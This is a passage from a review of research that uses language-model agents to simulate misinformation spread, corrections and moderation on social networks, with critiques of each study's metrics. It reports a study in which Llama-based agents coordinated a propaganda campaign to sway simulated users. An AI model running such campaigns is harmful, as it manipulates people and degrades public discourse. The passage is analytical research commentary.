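1. The program picks one agent, either at random or with a probability proportional to its number of friends.
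2. The agent reads its own and its friends' earlier posts and writes a new one.
3. The program adds the post to the histories of the agent and all its friends.
4. The agent marks each of the four rumours as true or false.

Three of the networks are artificial and one comes from real Facebook data. The sparsest is the small-world network, a type with mostly local links and a few shortcuts.

| Network | Agents | Links | Average connections | Clustering (0 to 1) |
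|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 396 | 7.9 | 0.08 |
| Scale-free | 100 | 390 | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Small-world | 100 | 200 | 4.0 | 0.21 |
| Facebook | 168 | 1,656 | 19.7 | 0.53 |

Clustering measures how often two friends of the same agent are also friends with each other. Rumours spread furthest on the small-world network, where one reached 50% of agents at its peak, and least on the Facebook network. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with many friends meet a wider range of views, and that agents in tight clusters resist rumours together. The second suggestion fits poorly with the table, since the small-world network is more clustered than the random and scale-free networks, where rumours spread less.

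The comparison also changes several things at once. The small-world network has half as many links as the other two artificial networks. The Facebook network has 68% more agents but the same 500 steps, so its average agent posts three times instead of five. That agent also reads the posts of about 20 friends instead of four, so any one rumour makes up less of what it sees. This dilution could produce the whole pattern. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, where agents see a single post and no competing material, more connections on random networks generally made spreading easier.

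Hu and colleagues then kept the scale-free network and varied which agents started with the rumour and which posted most. When the best-connected agents did both, all four rumours spread widely. When those agents posted most but the rumours started with randomly chosen agents, the dinosaur rumour reached nearly everyone and the others spread little. When both choices were random, every rumour spread only to a limited extent. In a last experiment, rumours spread less when agents had lower acceptance scores, which is how the prompt instructed the agents to behave.

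Across all the experiments, the share of agents affected ranged from none to 83%. In the network comparison alone it never exceeded 50%, so the higher figures reflect the other choices. The count could also include agents that no post about a rumour had reached, because every agent's prompt lists all the rumours, including those no friend has mentioned. The agent is told not to post about these but is still asked whether they are true, so it could count as affected if GPT-4o-mini merely found a rumour plausible.

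### When the network stops mattering

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) seems to contradict most of this. Dhayalkar measured how eight small open models changed their stated probability that a claim was true after hearing another agent's opinion, over 73,080 exchanges. He then fitted rules to these changes and used them to simulate 10,000 agents. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the population's final beliefs. The model's tendency to drift and the wording of the messages explained far more. With four of the eight models, the population became confident that false claims were true.

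The argument rests on a small bias that adds up. If each exchange raises the average belief by b, then after T exchanges the average is

m(T) = min(1, m(0) + T × b).

With b at one percentage point, a population that starts at 30% reaches certainty after 70 exchanges, and one that starts at 10% reaches it after 90. The starting beliefs affect only how long this takes.

The two groups of results are compatible because they concern different stages. Dhayalkar's agents keep exchanging opinions about a claim they all already have a view on. A network can strongly affect who hears a story but have little effect on what people conclude after hearing about it repeatedly. His result does raise a problem for long runs with repeated discussion, where the effects of the seed and the network may fade and leave mainly the model's bias.

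### Accounts that keep posting

Automated accounts that keep posting give each user many chances to share the false post. In Baumann and Starnini's model, an agent decides afresh whether to share a post each time another of its contacts shares it. If the chance of sharing is 10% each time, the chance that the agent has shared the post after five exposures is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. The agents have no memory, however, so repetition can't make them less likely to share.

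Orlando and colleagues, led from the University of Southern California, tested whether seeded accounts do better when they coordinate. Ten accounts promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's views and half against. All 50 accounts ran on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, and the simulation lasted 50 rounds. In one setting, the seeded accounts knew only their shared goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they periodically agreed on a joint plan.

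| Average result | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Posts in the resulting cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Audience diversity (0 to 1) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Joint planning increased ordinary users' re-shares by 59% compared with a shared goal alone. The average size of a cascade, which is the original post plus all the re-shares and comments that follow from it, rose by 19%. Cascade size also includes activity by the seeded accounts, so ordinary users' re-shares are the better measure of influence on others. Audience diversity, which measures how evenly engagement is spread over ordinary users, did not change significantly.

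Orlando and colleagues stress that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as planning. This is true of how tightly the accounts cooperated, but knowing teammates produced only about three-fifths of planning's gain in re-shares by ordinary users.

The feed may explain why the audience did not broaden. Each round, it showed each agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts the agent followed and half from randomly chosen others. With ten of the 50 accounts campaigning, hardly any agent could have avoided the campaign in any of the settings. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the university, reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

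Each setting ran only three times, with a single language model. The significance tests for cascade size must have pooled many posts from the same few runs, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. The ten accounts campaigned in every setting, so the study measures the effect of coordination on a campaign but not the effect of the campaign itself. Users could also adopt the hashtag without believing anything false or, as Orlando and colleagues note, without endorsing the campaign.

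## Measuring spread, belief and contact between opposing groups

A user can see a false post without sharing it, share it without believing it, or believe it and tell nobody. Take an invented network of 200 users, 20 of whom believe a false post and share it from the start. Of the other 180 users, 100 see the post and react as follows:

| Reaction | Share the post | Don't share it |
|---|---|---|
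| Believe it | 15 | 25 |
| Don't believe it | 10 | 50 |

The ten who share the post without believing it do so to question it.

Reach is the number of users who have received the post divided by the number of all users, here 120/200, or 60%. It counts a user who scrolled past the post the same as one who believed it. The share rate is the number of users who share the post divided by the number who see it, leaving out the original posters, here 25/100, or 25%. Together, the two measures help to explain how a policy works. If a platform hides the post from half of its audience, reach falls while the share rate stays at about 25%, whereas a warning label that makes users hesitate to share the post lowers the share rate.

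The misinformation ratio is the proportion of users who are misinformed, but papers differ on who counts as misinformed. In the example, the ratio is 30% if it counts the 60 users who believe the post, 22.5% if it counts the 45 who shared it, and 17.5% if it counts the 35 who did both. Huang and colleagues call *PolicySim*'s outcome both a "misinformation ratio" and a "propagation ratio", so their 40% could refer to believers or to sharers.

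Among real people, believing a claim and being willing to share it differ greatly. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys in which 1,571 Americans and South Koreans rated the accuracy of false claims and their own willingness to share them. They gave language models each participant's profile and asked the same questions, with belief and sharing in separate prompts. The table shows the rank correlation between belief and sharing, which is 1 if the people who believe a claim most are also the most willing to share it, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

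| Topic of the survey | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Some of this gap probably arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models, which removes random variation and tends to raise a correlation, whereas each person answered once. Still, if simulated users hardly ever share what they disbelieve, a simulation can't show how a policy affects people who do. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate.

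### Exposed and infected users

Many papers borrow their measures from epidemic models and report the fraction of users who are exposed or infected, but the definitions of these terms vary. In a model that *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) describes, an exposed user has seen the false story but not yet decided whether to spread it. A sceptic has seen it and chosen not to spread it, so the 25 silent believers in the example would count as sceptics.

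Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Simulation Framework for Disinformation Dissemination and Correction With Social Bots*, count users as exposed if they have encountered the story at least once. "Infected spreaders" believe the story and pass it on, while "uninfected spreaders" disbelieve it and pass on corrections. To tell these two groups apart, the program treats a repost without a comment as agreement and uses a language model to interpret any comment a user adds. By these definitions, the example has 120 exposed users, 35 infected spreaders and 10 uninfected spreaders. The silent believers are counted only as exposed, as are the 50 users who saw the post and dismissed it, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

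Qiao and colleagues simulated the spread of false stories in six communities, such as politics and sports, and found more uninfected than infected spreaders. If they had only counted sharers, they would have reported all of this activity as the spread of misinformation.

"Infected" can mean infected now or infected at any point in the run, and the two differ when agents can recover. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) uses two models to spread an extremist narrative through a network of agents. In one, infection is permanent, so the infected fraction equals the narrative's reach. In the other, an infected agent has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, so it stays infected for ten steps on average. The infected fraction can then fall while the narrative is still reaching new agents, but it can't fall to zero because the extremists who start the narrative never recover.

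### Taking the seed out of the count

The 30% in the example includes the 20 users who believed the post before the run began. Only 40 of the other 180 users came to believe it, or 22%. If s is the seeded share of users and m the misinformation ratio, the share of new cases among everyone else is

n = (m − s) / (1 − s),

provided that the seeded users all still believe the post. Here that is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.22.

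Now suppose a policy reduces the number of misinformed users from 60 to 40, but all 20 seeded users still believe the post.

| What the study counts | No policy | With policy | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misinformed users | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 33% |
| New cases only | 40 of 180 (22%) | 20 of 180 (11%) | 50% |

The policy prevents 20 cases either way but, as with *PolicySim*'s figures, it looks better when the seed is left out.

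The correction makes little difference when a small seed produces a large cascade. In one of Baumann and Starnini's simulations, on a random network with an average of two connections per user, a post about gun rights started with 1.6% of users and ended with about 73%. Excluding the seed users from the calculation lowers the result by less than half a percentage point.

It can also mislead if seeded users change their minds. Suppose a fact-check persuades 10 of the 20 seeded users to drop the false belief and prevents 10 new cases. The run again ends with 40 misinformed users, but 30 of them are new cases, so new cases have fallen from 40 to 30, or by 25%. Subtracting all 20 seeded users from the total would give only 20 new cases and a fall of 50%. A study therefore has to track the seeded users separately. In *PolicySim*, the algorithm earns a reward when a misinformed user stops being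 misinformed, so the design at least allows for this.

### The size, shape and speed of a cascade

Cascade size is the number of users or posts in the chain of activity that starts from a single original post. In their study of coordinated accounts, Orlando and colleagues counted the original post with its re-shares and comments. Baumann and Starnini use the fraction of users who have shared the post by the end. A long argument between two users in the comments increases the first measure but not the second.

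Cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. Depth is the largest number of re-sharing steps between the original poster and any other user in the cascade. Breadth is the largest number of users who are the same number of steps from the original poster. Structural virality combines the two in one figure, the average number of steps between all pairs of users in the cascade.

| Cascade of ten users | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality |
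|---|---|---|---|
| Nine users re-share directly from the source | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Each user re-shares from the previous one | 9 | 1 | 3.7 |

The first cascade depends on one account with a large audience, and the second on a series of users who each persuade one more. All three measures require a record of whom each user got the post from. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, an agent has no single source for the post, because it reacts to the number of its contacts who support it. To measure depth, a modeller would have to pick one of those contacts as the source by some rule, and the rule would affect the measured depth.

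Researchers can sometimes compare only the shape of a simulated cascade with real data. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tried to reproduce real cascades on a partial network of followers. Even when every simulated user re-shared everything, the hateful cascades reached only 8% to 24% of their real size, because most of the people who had spread them were missing from the network. The harmless cascade reached 87%. The study therefore compares structural virality and the percentage of spread between communities, both of which it calls scale-invariant. This is only roughly true of structural virality. It never exceeds 2 when everyone re-shares from the source, but it rises from 3.7 for a chain of ten users to about 34 for a chain of 100.

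The time to reach half the users is the first round in which reach is at least 50%. It can reveal when a policy delays a post without changing its final reach. The measure is undefined in runs where the post never reaches half the users, so averaging only the other runs would leave out the policy's best results. It also depends on the number of seed users. In a network of 200 where reach doubles every round, a post passes the halfway mark in round 7 if it starts with one user and in round 3 if it starts with 20, even though the users behave identically.

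The measured timing of spread also depends on which population is chosen. In the simulations by Qiao and colleagues, a false story typically peaked after about 24 steps in the community most interested in it, but took 60 to 72 steps to spread through the whole network.

When false posts circulate among true ones, researchers can report the false posts' share of all engagement:

engagement with false posts / engagement with all posts.

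If one post in ten is false and false posts get 10% of the likes, shares and comments, users treat them like any other post. False posts' share of engagement can fall even when users engage with them as much as before. For example, if they get 30 of 300 reactions before a policy and 30 of 400 after it, their share falls from 10% to 7.5%. A policy that halves engagement with all posts, true and false, leaves the share at 10%. Comments also complicate the measure, because a reply that corrects a false post adds to its engagement.

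### Contact between opposing groups

Some policies aim to bring users with opposing views into contact. The cross-group interaction ratio is the share of all interactions that occur between members of different groups. Whether a value such as 0.30 is high depends on the groups' sizes.

Suppose that a share p of users belong to group A and the rest, 1 − p, to group B. If users interact at random, the first participant belongs to A and the second to B with probability p(1 − p). The reverse happens with the same probability, so the expected ratio is

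p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If users mix at random, the expected share of interactions between groups A and B is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of users in A. This benchmark is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 for an even split and 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 when 80% of users are in one group. An observed cross-group share of 0.30 would therefore indicate considerable separation in the first network and almost none in the second. Using group sizes for p assumes that both groups are equally active. If the groups are equal in size but members of A account for 80% of participants in interactions, p should be 0.8 and the benchmark is again 0.32. Neutral users also lower the benchmark. If 40% of users are for, 40% against and 20% neutral, and only contact between opponents counts, random mixing gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32.

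The same-group edge ratio is the number of links between users in the same group divided by the number of all links. It describes the network rather than the activity on it, so it doesn't change when a new feed leads users to argue with strangers, unless they start following one another. If users in two groups link at random, the expected ratio is 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of users. With an 80/20 split this is 68%, so a network with that ratio is not segregated.

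Stance assortativity corrects for group size. For two groups, it is

r = (same-group edge ratio − ratio expected at random) / (1 − ratio expected at random).

The assortativity coefficient r is 0 if users link at random, 1 if all links stay within groups, and negative if users prefer to link to the other group. If 84% of links are within groups, r is 0.68 when the groups are equal in size (0.34/0.50) but 0.50 when they are split 80/20 (0.16/0.32). If stances are scores between −1 and 1, r is the correlation between the scores at the two ends of each link. This version doesn't measure how extreme the views are, so if every user's score shrank to a tenth, r would stay the same even though the network would be far less polarised.

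More contact between opposing groups isn't necessarily an improvement, because they may only be insulting each other, so researchers also report toxicity, a score from 0 to 1 that a classifier assigns to each message. In *PolicySim*, one comparison algorithm raised the cross-group ratio from 0.04 to 0.50 but also average toxicity from 0.056 to 0.063.

Average toxicity across a whole platform can be misleading because it depends on how often opposing groups interact. Suppose messages between opponents have a toxicity of 0.20 and messages between allies 0.02. If cross-group contact rises from 10% to 50% of interactions, average toxicity nearly triples, from 0.038 to 0.11, without anyone becoming ruder. To find out whether opponents treat each other better or worse under a policy, researchers have to measure toxicity separately for cross-group messages.

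### Discussion among like-minded agents

Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, studied which companions agents choose and how like-minded company affects their judgement. They first recreated an experiment from 1966 in which a participant discussed an issue with four people, two of each race, and then chose two of them to have coffee with or work with. One person of each race agreed with the participant and the other disagreed. Human participants chose the two who agreed with them 20% to 40% of the time on a university campus, and about 60% in a second experiment with job applicants. Choosing at random would produce that pair about 17% of the time. Averaged over both experiments, GPT-3.5 chose the like-minded pair 93% of the time, and two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did so about two-thirds of the time. Simulated users who decide for themselves whom to follow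 may therefore separate into like-minded groups more readily than people do.

In the main test, four agents judged whether a political news item was true. The prompt simply told each agent to assume that it was a Democrat or a Republican. The discussion had four rounds:

1. Each agent gives an initial verdict.
2. The agents try to convince one another.
3. The prompt asks them to be open to the others' views.
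4. Each agent gives a final verdict.

Borah and colleagues used 5,000 items from each of two datasets, with equal numbers of true and false items. The correctness rate is the share of verdicts that were correct. In groups that were all Democrat or all Republican, the rate fell from the first round to the last for all three models on both datasets. The table gives the final rates, averaged over the datasets. The mixed groups had two agents from each party.

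| Model | All Democrats | All Republicans | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 44% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 40% | 39% | 49% |

The 7 to 17 percentage point advantage of mixed groups suggests that the makeup of a group matters and that the decline doesn't come only from being asked twice. But on two of the three models, the like-minded groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance. The agents judge political news poorly in either kind of group, so it is risky to draw conclusions about people from them.

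The correctness rate also combines two kinds of error, believing a false item and rejecting a true one. A group that called every item misinformation would score 50% and believe nothing false. Borah and colleagues interpret the falling rates as growing "misinformation dissemination", but the rates could also fall if a group became more suspicious of true news. The agents also don't disseminate anything, since they only judge items that all four have already seen.

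The same problem affects the countermeasure results. Reminding agents after the first round to judge accurately, and not by party, raised the final rates in every like-minded group. Giving them a persona open to other political views worked better, with final rates of 52% to 68%. The abstract reports that the best strategies reduce misinformation dissemination by up to 37%, but that figure is a relative increase in correct verdicts.

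### How a message changes as users retell it

The measures so far rely on everyone receiving the same post, but language-model agents often rewrite what they pass on. In *MPCG*, for example, Chong, Tang and Tung had an uncensored language model reinterpret claims over several rounds from different ideological perspectives. After a few retellings, a count of users reached may combine people who read quite different claims.

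Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, measured this drift by checking which facts remained after each rewrite. They passed ten news articles of 100 to 200 words along chains of 30 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each agent saw only the previous version and rewrote it to suit one of 21 personas, such as a medical expert, a lifestyle influencer or a young parent. After every rewrite, an auditor program tried to answer ten factual questions about the original article from the new text. The misinformation index is the number of questions it could no longer answer correctly, from 0 to 10. The average index over the 30 rewrites is the misinformation propagation rate, which Maurya and colleagues label by severity.

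There were 210 chains in which all 30 agents had the same persona, and 210 in which the personas were drawn at random.

| Label | Average facts lost, out of 10 | Chains with one persona | Chains with mixed personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Up to 1 | 47 | 13 |
| Lie | More than 1, up to 3 | 97 | 18 |
| Propaganda | More than 3 | 66 | 179 |

Chains of experts, investigative journalists and neutral news agencies lost fewer than two facts on average, while chains of young parents lost the most, at 5.5. In the ten worst single-persona chains, the index usually rose sharply between the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high.

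The labels are much stronger than the measurement supports, because the auditor doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a false one. An accurate one-sentence summary of an article would fail most of the ten questions and count as propaganda. If each remaining fact has a 2.5% chance of disappearing at each rewrite, the number of missing facts averages 3.1 across a chain of 30 rewrites, which is enough for the "propaganda" label even if none of them contains a false statement. This may explain why young parents scored worse than personas such as the sensationalist news agency, which averaged between 2 and 3. Maurya and colleagues describe that agency as exaggerating for popularity or money, but a writer can exaggerate a story and still keep the names and dates.

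Omission can also explain much of the result for mixed chains, which Maurya and colleagues attribute to interactions between different personas. Once one careless agent drops a fact, the careful agents after it have no way to look it up, so a chain is only about as faithful as its least faithful members. In some mixed chains, however, the index rose as high as 5 and later fell back to 1 or 0. Because the agents couldn't see the original, either GPT-4o guessed the missing facts correctly or the auditor's scoring was inconsistent.

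Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Stepwise Deception*, measured changes in tone as well as in facts. Their simulation, called FUSE, gives a true story to all 40 agents and lets them exchange versions with their neighbours for 30 days. Each agent has one of four roles: spreaders share quickly without checking, commentators add opinions, verifiers check first, and bystanders mostly don't take part. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini, which also compares each version with the original and scores the change from 1 to 10 on six measures: sentiment, new information, certainty, style, references to time, and perspective. Total deviation is the average of the six scores.

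An average of this kind can give a false version a lower deviation score than a true one. Suppose a retelling reverses the central fact but keeps the neutral style, scoring 10 for new information and 1 on the other five criteria. Its total deviation is 2.5. An accurate but emotional retelling that scores 8 for sentiment, style and perspective and 1 on the other three has a total deviation of 4.5.

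To check the scores, three doctoral students rated 50 items on the same six criteria. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with the model's, so the model usually ranks items much as people do. But the correlation would be just as high if the model scored every item two points too high, so it doesn't show that any particular level of deviation should count as "fake".

By the end of the run, a political story about Argentina's debt had a total deviation of 6.6, compared with 3.5 for a science story about gene editing. Liu and colleagues found consistent differences with a larger set of 120 stories. For a story about the attack on Donald Trump at a rally, deviation also varied with the network, ending at 4.2 on a random network, 5.0 on a scale-free one and 6.7 on one with tight clusters. Removing the commentators reduced deviation more than removing any other role, as expected, since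 they are prompted to modify the news or add their views.

Liu and colleagues also report a half-deviation time, the point at which average deviation reaches half its maximum. Both the political and the science story reached it on the first day, after a single round of rewriting. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish the two topics, even though deviation peaked on day 4 for the political story and day 23 for the science story.

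Finally, they added an official agent that intervenes when versions have drifted too far from the original. Its first statement, on day 6, lowered deviation by 38% compared with a run without it. The reduction had shrunk to 22% by day 12 and was 32% after a second statement on day 16. The official statement repeats the original story and declares it true, so an agent that merely copies it lowers deviation, whether or not the agent is supposed to believe it.

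## Fact-checks, community notes and corrections

A platform can respond to a false post by removing it, attaching a note to it or circulating a correction. Liu and colleagues used their *MOSAIC* simulation to compare removal, notes and a combination of both with no moderation at all. Each run starts with 50 agents on a scale-free network and lasts 40 steps, during which the program feeds in news items, one in ten of them false. The false items come from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists track misinformation, and the true ones from major news outlets. The four conditions work as follows:

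- Without moderation, agents can like, share, comment on or ignore a post.
- Under third-party checking, a separate language model reviews five posts per step, giving priority to popular and flagged ones, and judges each to be true, false or unverified. The program removes a post if the checker calls it false with a confidence of at least 0.9.
- Under community checking, agents can also write notes on posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful.
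- Under hybrid checking, both systems run together. The checker gives priority to posts with notes, and a confidence of 0.7 is enough for removal.

### Engagement with false posts under moderation

Liu and colleagues ran every condition with three models as the agents: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that all three methods suppress misinformation and increase engagement with true news. Their counts support the increase for true news, but the evidence of suppression is patchy. The table gives the number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, out of the total for all posts.

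| Model | No moderation | Third-party | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 of 358 (3.4%) | 374 of 7,313 (5.1%) | 35 of 1,180 (3.0%) | 249 of 7,372 (3.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 of 6,609 (2.3%) | 736 of 15,225 (4.8%) | 125 of 9,447 (1.3%) | 395 of 13,784 (2.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 of 1,158 (3.3%) | 349 of 13,857 (2.5%) | 0 of 1,495 (0%) | 12 of 16,300 (0.1%) |

Engagement with false posts rose in six of the nine comparisons with the unmoderated run. Total activity also rose, so the percentage of engagement that involved false posts is a fairer measure. With GPT-4o, third-party checking raised this percentage from 3.4% to 5.1%. It was 7.4% when the checker could search the web, and 3.6% when the checker could search the web and reviewed ten posts per step. Third-party or hybrid checking lowered the percentage only with Claude. Community notes lowered it with all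 three models, but the fall with GPT-4o, from 3.4% to 3.0%, is negligible because two fewer interactions with false posts in the unmoderated run would have put the baseline at 2.8%.

These results don't show that third-party checking makes matters worse. The baseline has only 12 interactions, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 6% even if the interactions were independent, which they aren't.

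Liu and colleagues nevertheless rate third-party checking as the most effective method because it gave true news the largest lead over false news. This lead can grow when agents become more active, even if their preference for true news weakens. With GPT-4o and no moderation, true posts drew an average of 0.77 interactions and false posts 0.24. Under third-party checking, the averages were 17.1 and 8.3. The lead grew from about half an interaction to nearly nine, while the ratio of interactions on true posts to those on false posts fell from 3.2 to 2.1.

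DeepSeek agents never shared a false post in any condition, so moderation had no onward spread to suppress. Most of the engagement with false posts in those runs was comments, some of which may have been objections. Even without moderation, agents with all three models preferred true posts to false ones, so the simulation starts with a much milder problem than a real platform has.

### How accurate the checkers were

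Precision is the percentage of posts identified as false that really are false. Recall is the percentage of false posts that the checkers identify.

| Model | Third-party, precision / recall | Community, precision / recall | Hybrid, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% / 64% | 46% / 45% | 74% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% / 50% | 63% / 45% | 100% / 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% / 0% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 81% |

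With GPT-4o, nearly four out of five posts that the third-party checker called false were true. Adding web search raised the checker's recall to 100% but left its precision at 22%. With both web search and ten posts reviewed per step, precision was 51% and recall was 90%.

Liu and colleagues interpret the 100% recall as catching every false post, but the third-party figures probably cover only the false posts that the checker reviewed. The run had 45 false posts, and the unrounded recall without web search is 63.6%. That can't be a percentage of all 45, because catching 28 would give 62.2% and catching 29 would give 64.4%, but it matches 7 out of 11. At five posts per step, the checker could review at most 200 of the run's 450 posts. The community and hybrid figures are consistent with the full number of false posts, so comparing their recall with that of third-party checking is misleading.

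The Claude result is the strangest because false posts' share of engagement fell from 3.3% to 2.5% and total engagement rose twelvefold. The third-party checker didn't correctly identify any false posts, so successful removal of false posts can't explain either change.

Differences in the agents' instructions may explain part of the effect. Only the prompt for unmoderated agents invited them to engage with surprising or novel information and share it. Agents under third-party checking received a plain list of actions. Under hybrid checking, the prompt told agents to pay attention to official verdicts and notes, and it gave them extra things to do. The invitation could have inflated engagement with false posts in the baseline, which would make the policies look better than they are. A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same instructions and change only what the platform does.

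Liu and colleagues suggest that agents hold back when they are unsure whether a post is true, and that moderation reassures them. That may be right, since agents can see verdicts beside the posts. Testing it would require a run with the same prompt and meaningless verdicts.

A simulation of community checking also depends on whether language models judge notes as people do. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human ratings of real notes from Weibo, where users can submit corrections to other people's posts. Four language models rated the notes from 1 to 5 for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.21 to 0.25 with human ratings and were systematically too low, especially for evidence and objectivity. Fifty agents running on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so their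 errors are less likely to offset one another than those of human raters.

### Corrections spread by automated accounts

Corrections can also come from other users. In MADD, a simulation by Qiao and colleagues, automated accounts equal in number to 15% of each community spread a false story, while others equal to 5% spread corrections. Qiao and colleagues modelled the ordinary users, about 100 in each of the six communities, on real X accounts and ran them on DeepSeek-V3.

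The corrective accounts used either facts or a narrative. One false claim was that the congressional committee on the January 2021 Capitol attack had destroyed all its records. The factual correction cited the committee's 845-page report and more than 100 published transcripts. In a narrative version, a committee member recalled a young witness in tears and explained that the committee had withheld some material to protect such people. This version also mentioned the published transcripts, so the comparison is between facts alone and facts set in a story.

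Each user has a trust threshold T between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the user harder to fool. The program updates it by the rule

new T = T + ½(1 − e^(−C/2)) − ½(1 − e^(−D/2)),

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. C is the user's exposure to corrections and D the exposure to the false story. Both are sums over the neighbours who passed the material on, with each neighbour's influence multiplied by a score for how persuasive the user would find the message. A language model assigns that score. The probability that the user recognises the story as false is then

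1 − (1 − T) × P,

where P is the story's plausibility.

If T is 0.5 and P is 0.6, the user recognises the story with a probability of 0.70. After corrections with C = 1 and no further exposure to the story, T rises to 0.70 and the probability of recognition rises to 0.82.

Under this rule, a correction can never lower a user's threshold, and any correction with some persuasive force raises it, so the benefit of corrections is partly an assumption of the model. Qiao and colleagues also set the rule's constants by hand. They checked the rule by having a language model estimate the thresholds directly, and the two methods produced similar trends. This supports using the rule in place of the language model, with 76% fewer tokens, but it isn't evidence about people.

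The simulation can also compare kinds of correction. Among early corrections, factual ones reduced the spread more than narrative ones did in the business, politics and technology communities. The two kinds worked about equally well in education and sports, and neither had much effect in entertainment. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the subjective nature of entertainment. But each community had its own false story, so the result may reflect that story or the persuasiveness scores the model gave to the corrections for it.

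They also varied the number of corrective accounts. Without any, the proportion of users who believed and spread the story stayed high, at around 23%, and declined slowly. Raising the share of corrective accounts from 5% to 30% made the proportion of believers and spreaders fall faster between steps 24 and 48, but the runs with corrections then converged.

### Timing a correction

In MADD, early corrections began at step 12 of 72, well before the false story usually peaked. Middle corrections began at step 36 and late ones at step 48, both after the peak. Middle and late corrections had little effect in most communities, and in politics and business the false story sometimes spread more than it did without them.

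Qiao and colleagues suggest that users who have long believed a story see a correction as a threat to their views. The threshold rule doesn't include this reaction, so the increase must come from something else, such as the posts the language model writes and shares, or random variation between runs. The comparison also favours early corrections because they had 60 steps to work, while late ones had only 24.

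In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) removed this advantage by giving every campaign the same budget. Their population has 30 agents, each of which reads the posts of four others and rewrites its own opinion every round. A proponent argues that a claim is true and a challenger argues that it is false. Each can send 250 messages, and each message reaches one agent. A campaign spends its budget early (rounds 1 to 9), late (17 to 25) or evenly over all 25 rounds. Eight rounds without campaign messages follow, to test whether the effect lasts.

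After the run, a separate model scores every opinion from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance). The outcome is the average score minus the average in a run with the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no campaigns. The main timing experiment used the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions. The table shows four of the nine combinations.

| Proponent's schedule | Challenger's schedule | Proponent's gain |
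|---|---|---|
| Early | Late | +0.15 |
| Late | Even | +0.13 |
| Early | Early | +0.06 |
| Late | Late | +0.03 |

The proponent gained most when the two sides spent their budgets at different times. When the proponent posted early or late, the challenger, who acts as the fact-checker, did best by posting at the same time. At least one side can therefore always do better by switching schedules, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Nasim and Fay also ran the same schedules on numerical agents that follow the bounded confidence model. There, the side that spoke last won, so both sides did best to spend late.

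The result suggests that a fact-checker with few resources should use them to answer a campaign while it is running rather than afterwards, but the evidence is thin. The proponent's gain averaged 0.042 higher when the schedules differed than when they matched, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.072. Nasim and Fay found the same pattern for a claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality, but in that test the challenger often argued for the claim it was supposed to attack. They did not test timing on a false claim.

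### Opinions that change without a campaign

Nasim and Fay also ran their simulation on eight claims without any campaigns. Starting attitudes were the same for every claim, but the average score fell by 0.15 for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 for the claim about child mortality. When both campaigns were active, this drift accounted for about two-fifths of the total change on the MMR claim. Anyone who compared only the first and last rounds would have attributed the whole change to the campaigns.

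In these runs, opinions drifted towards the evidence. Dhayalkar's populations became confident in false claims with four of the eight models he tested, so the direction of drift depends on the model. The variance of opinions also fell on every claim, by 29% to 45%, without any campaign. An experimenter could easily mistake that fall for the effect of a policy reducing polarisation.

In MADD, users' trust thresholds rose even when there were no corrective accounts, because some users recognised the story as false and passed on corrections themselves. In an extended run of 120 steps with early factual corrections, the average threshold in the business community rose from about 0.45 to 0.72, and fewer than 5% of users remained under the story's influence. Qiao and colleagues credit the corrections, but they report no uncorrected run of the same length, so some of the improvement might have happened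 without them.

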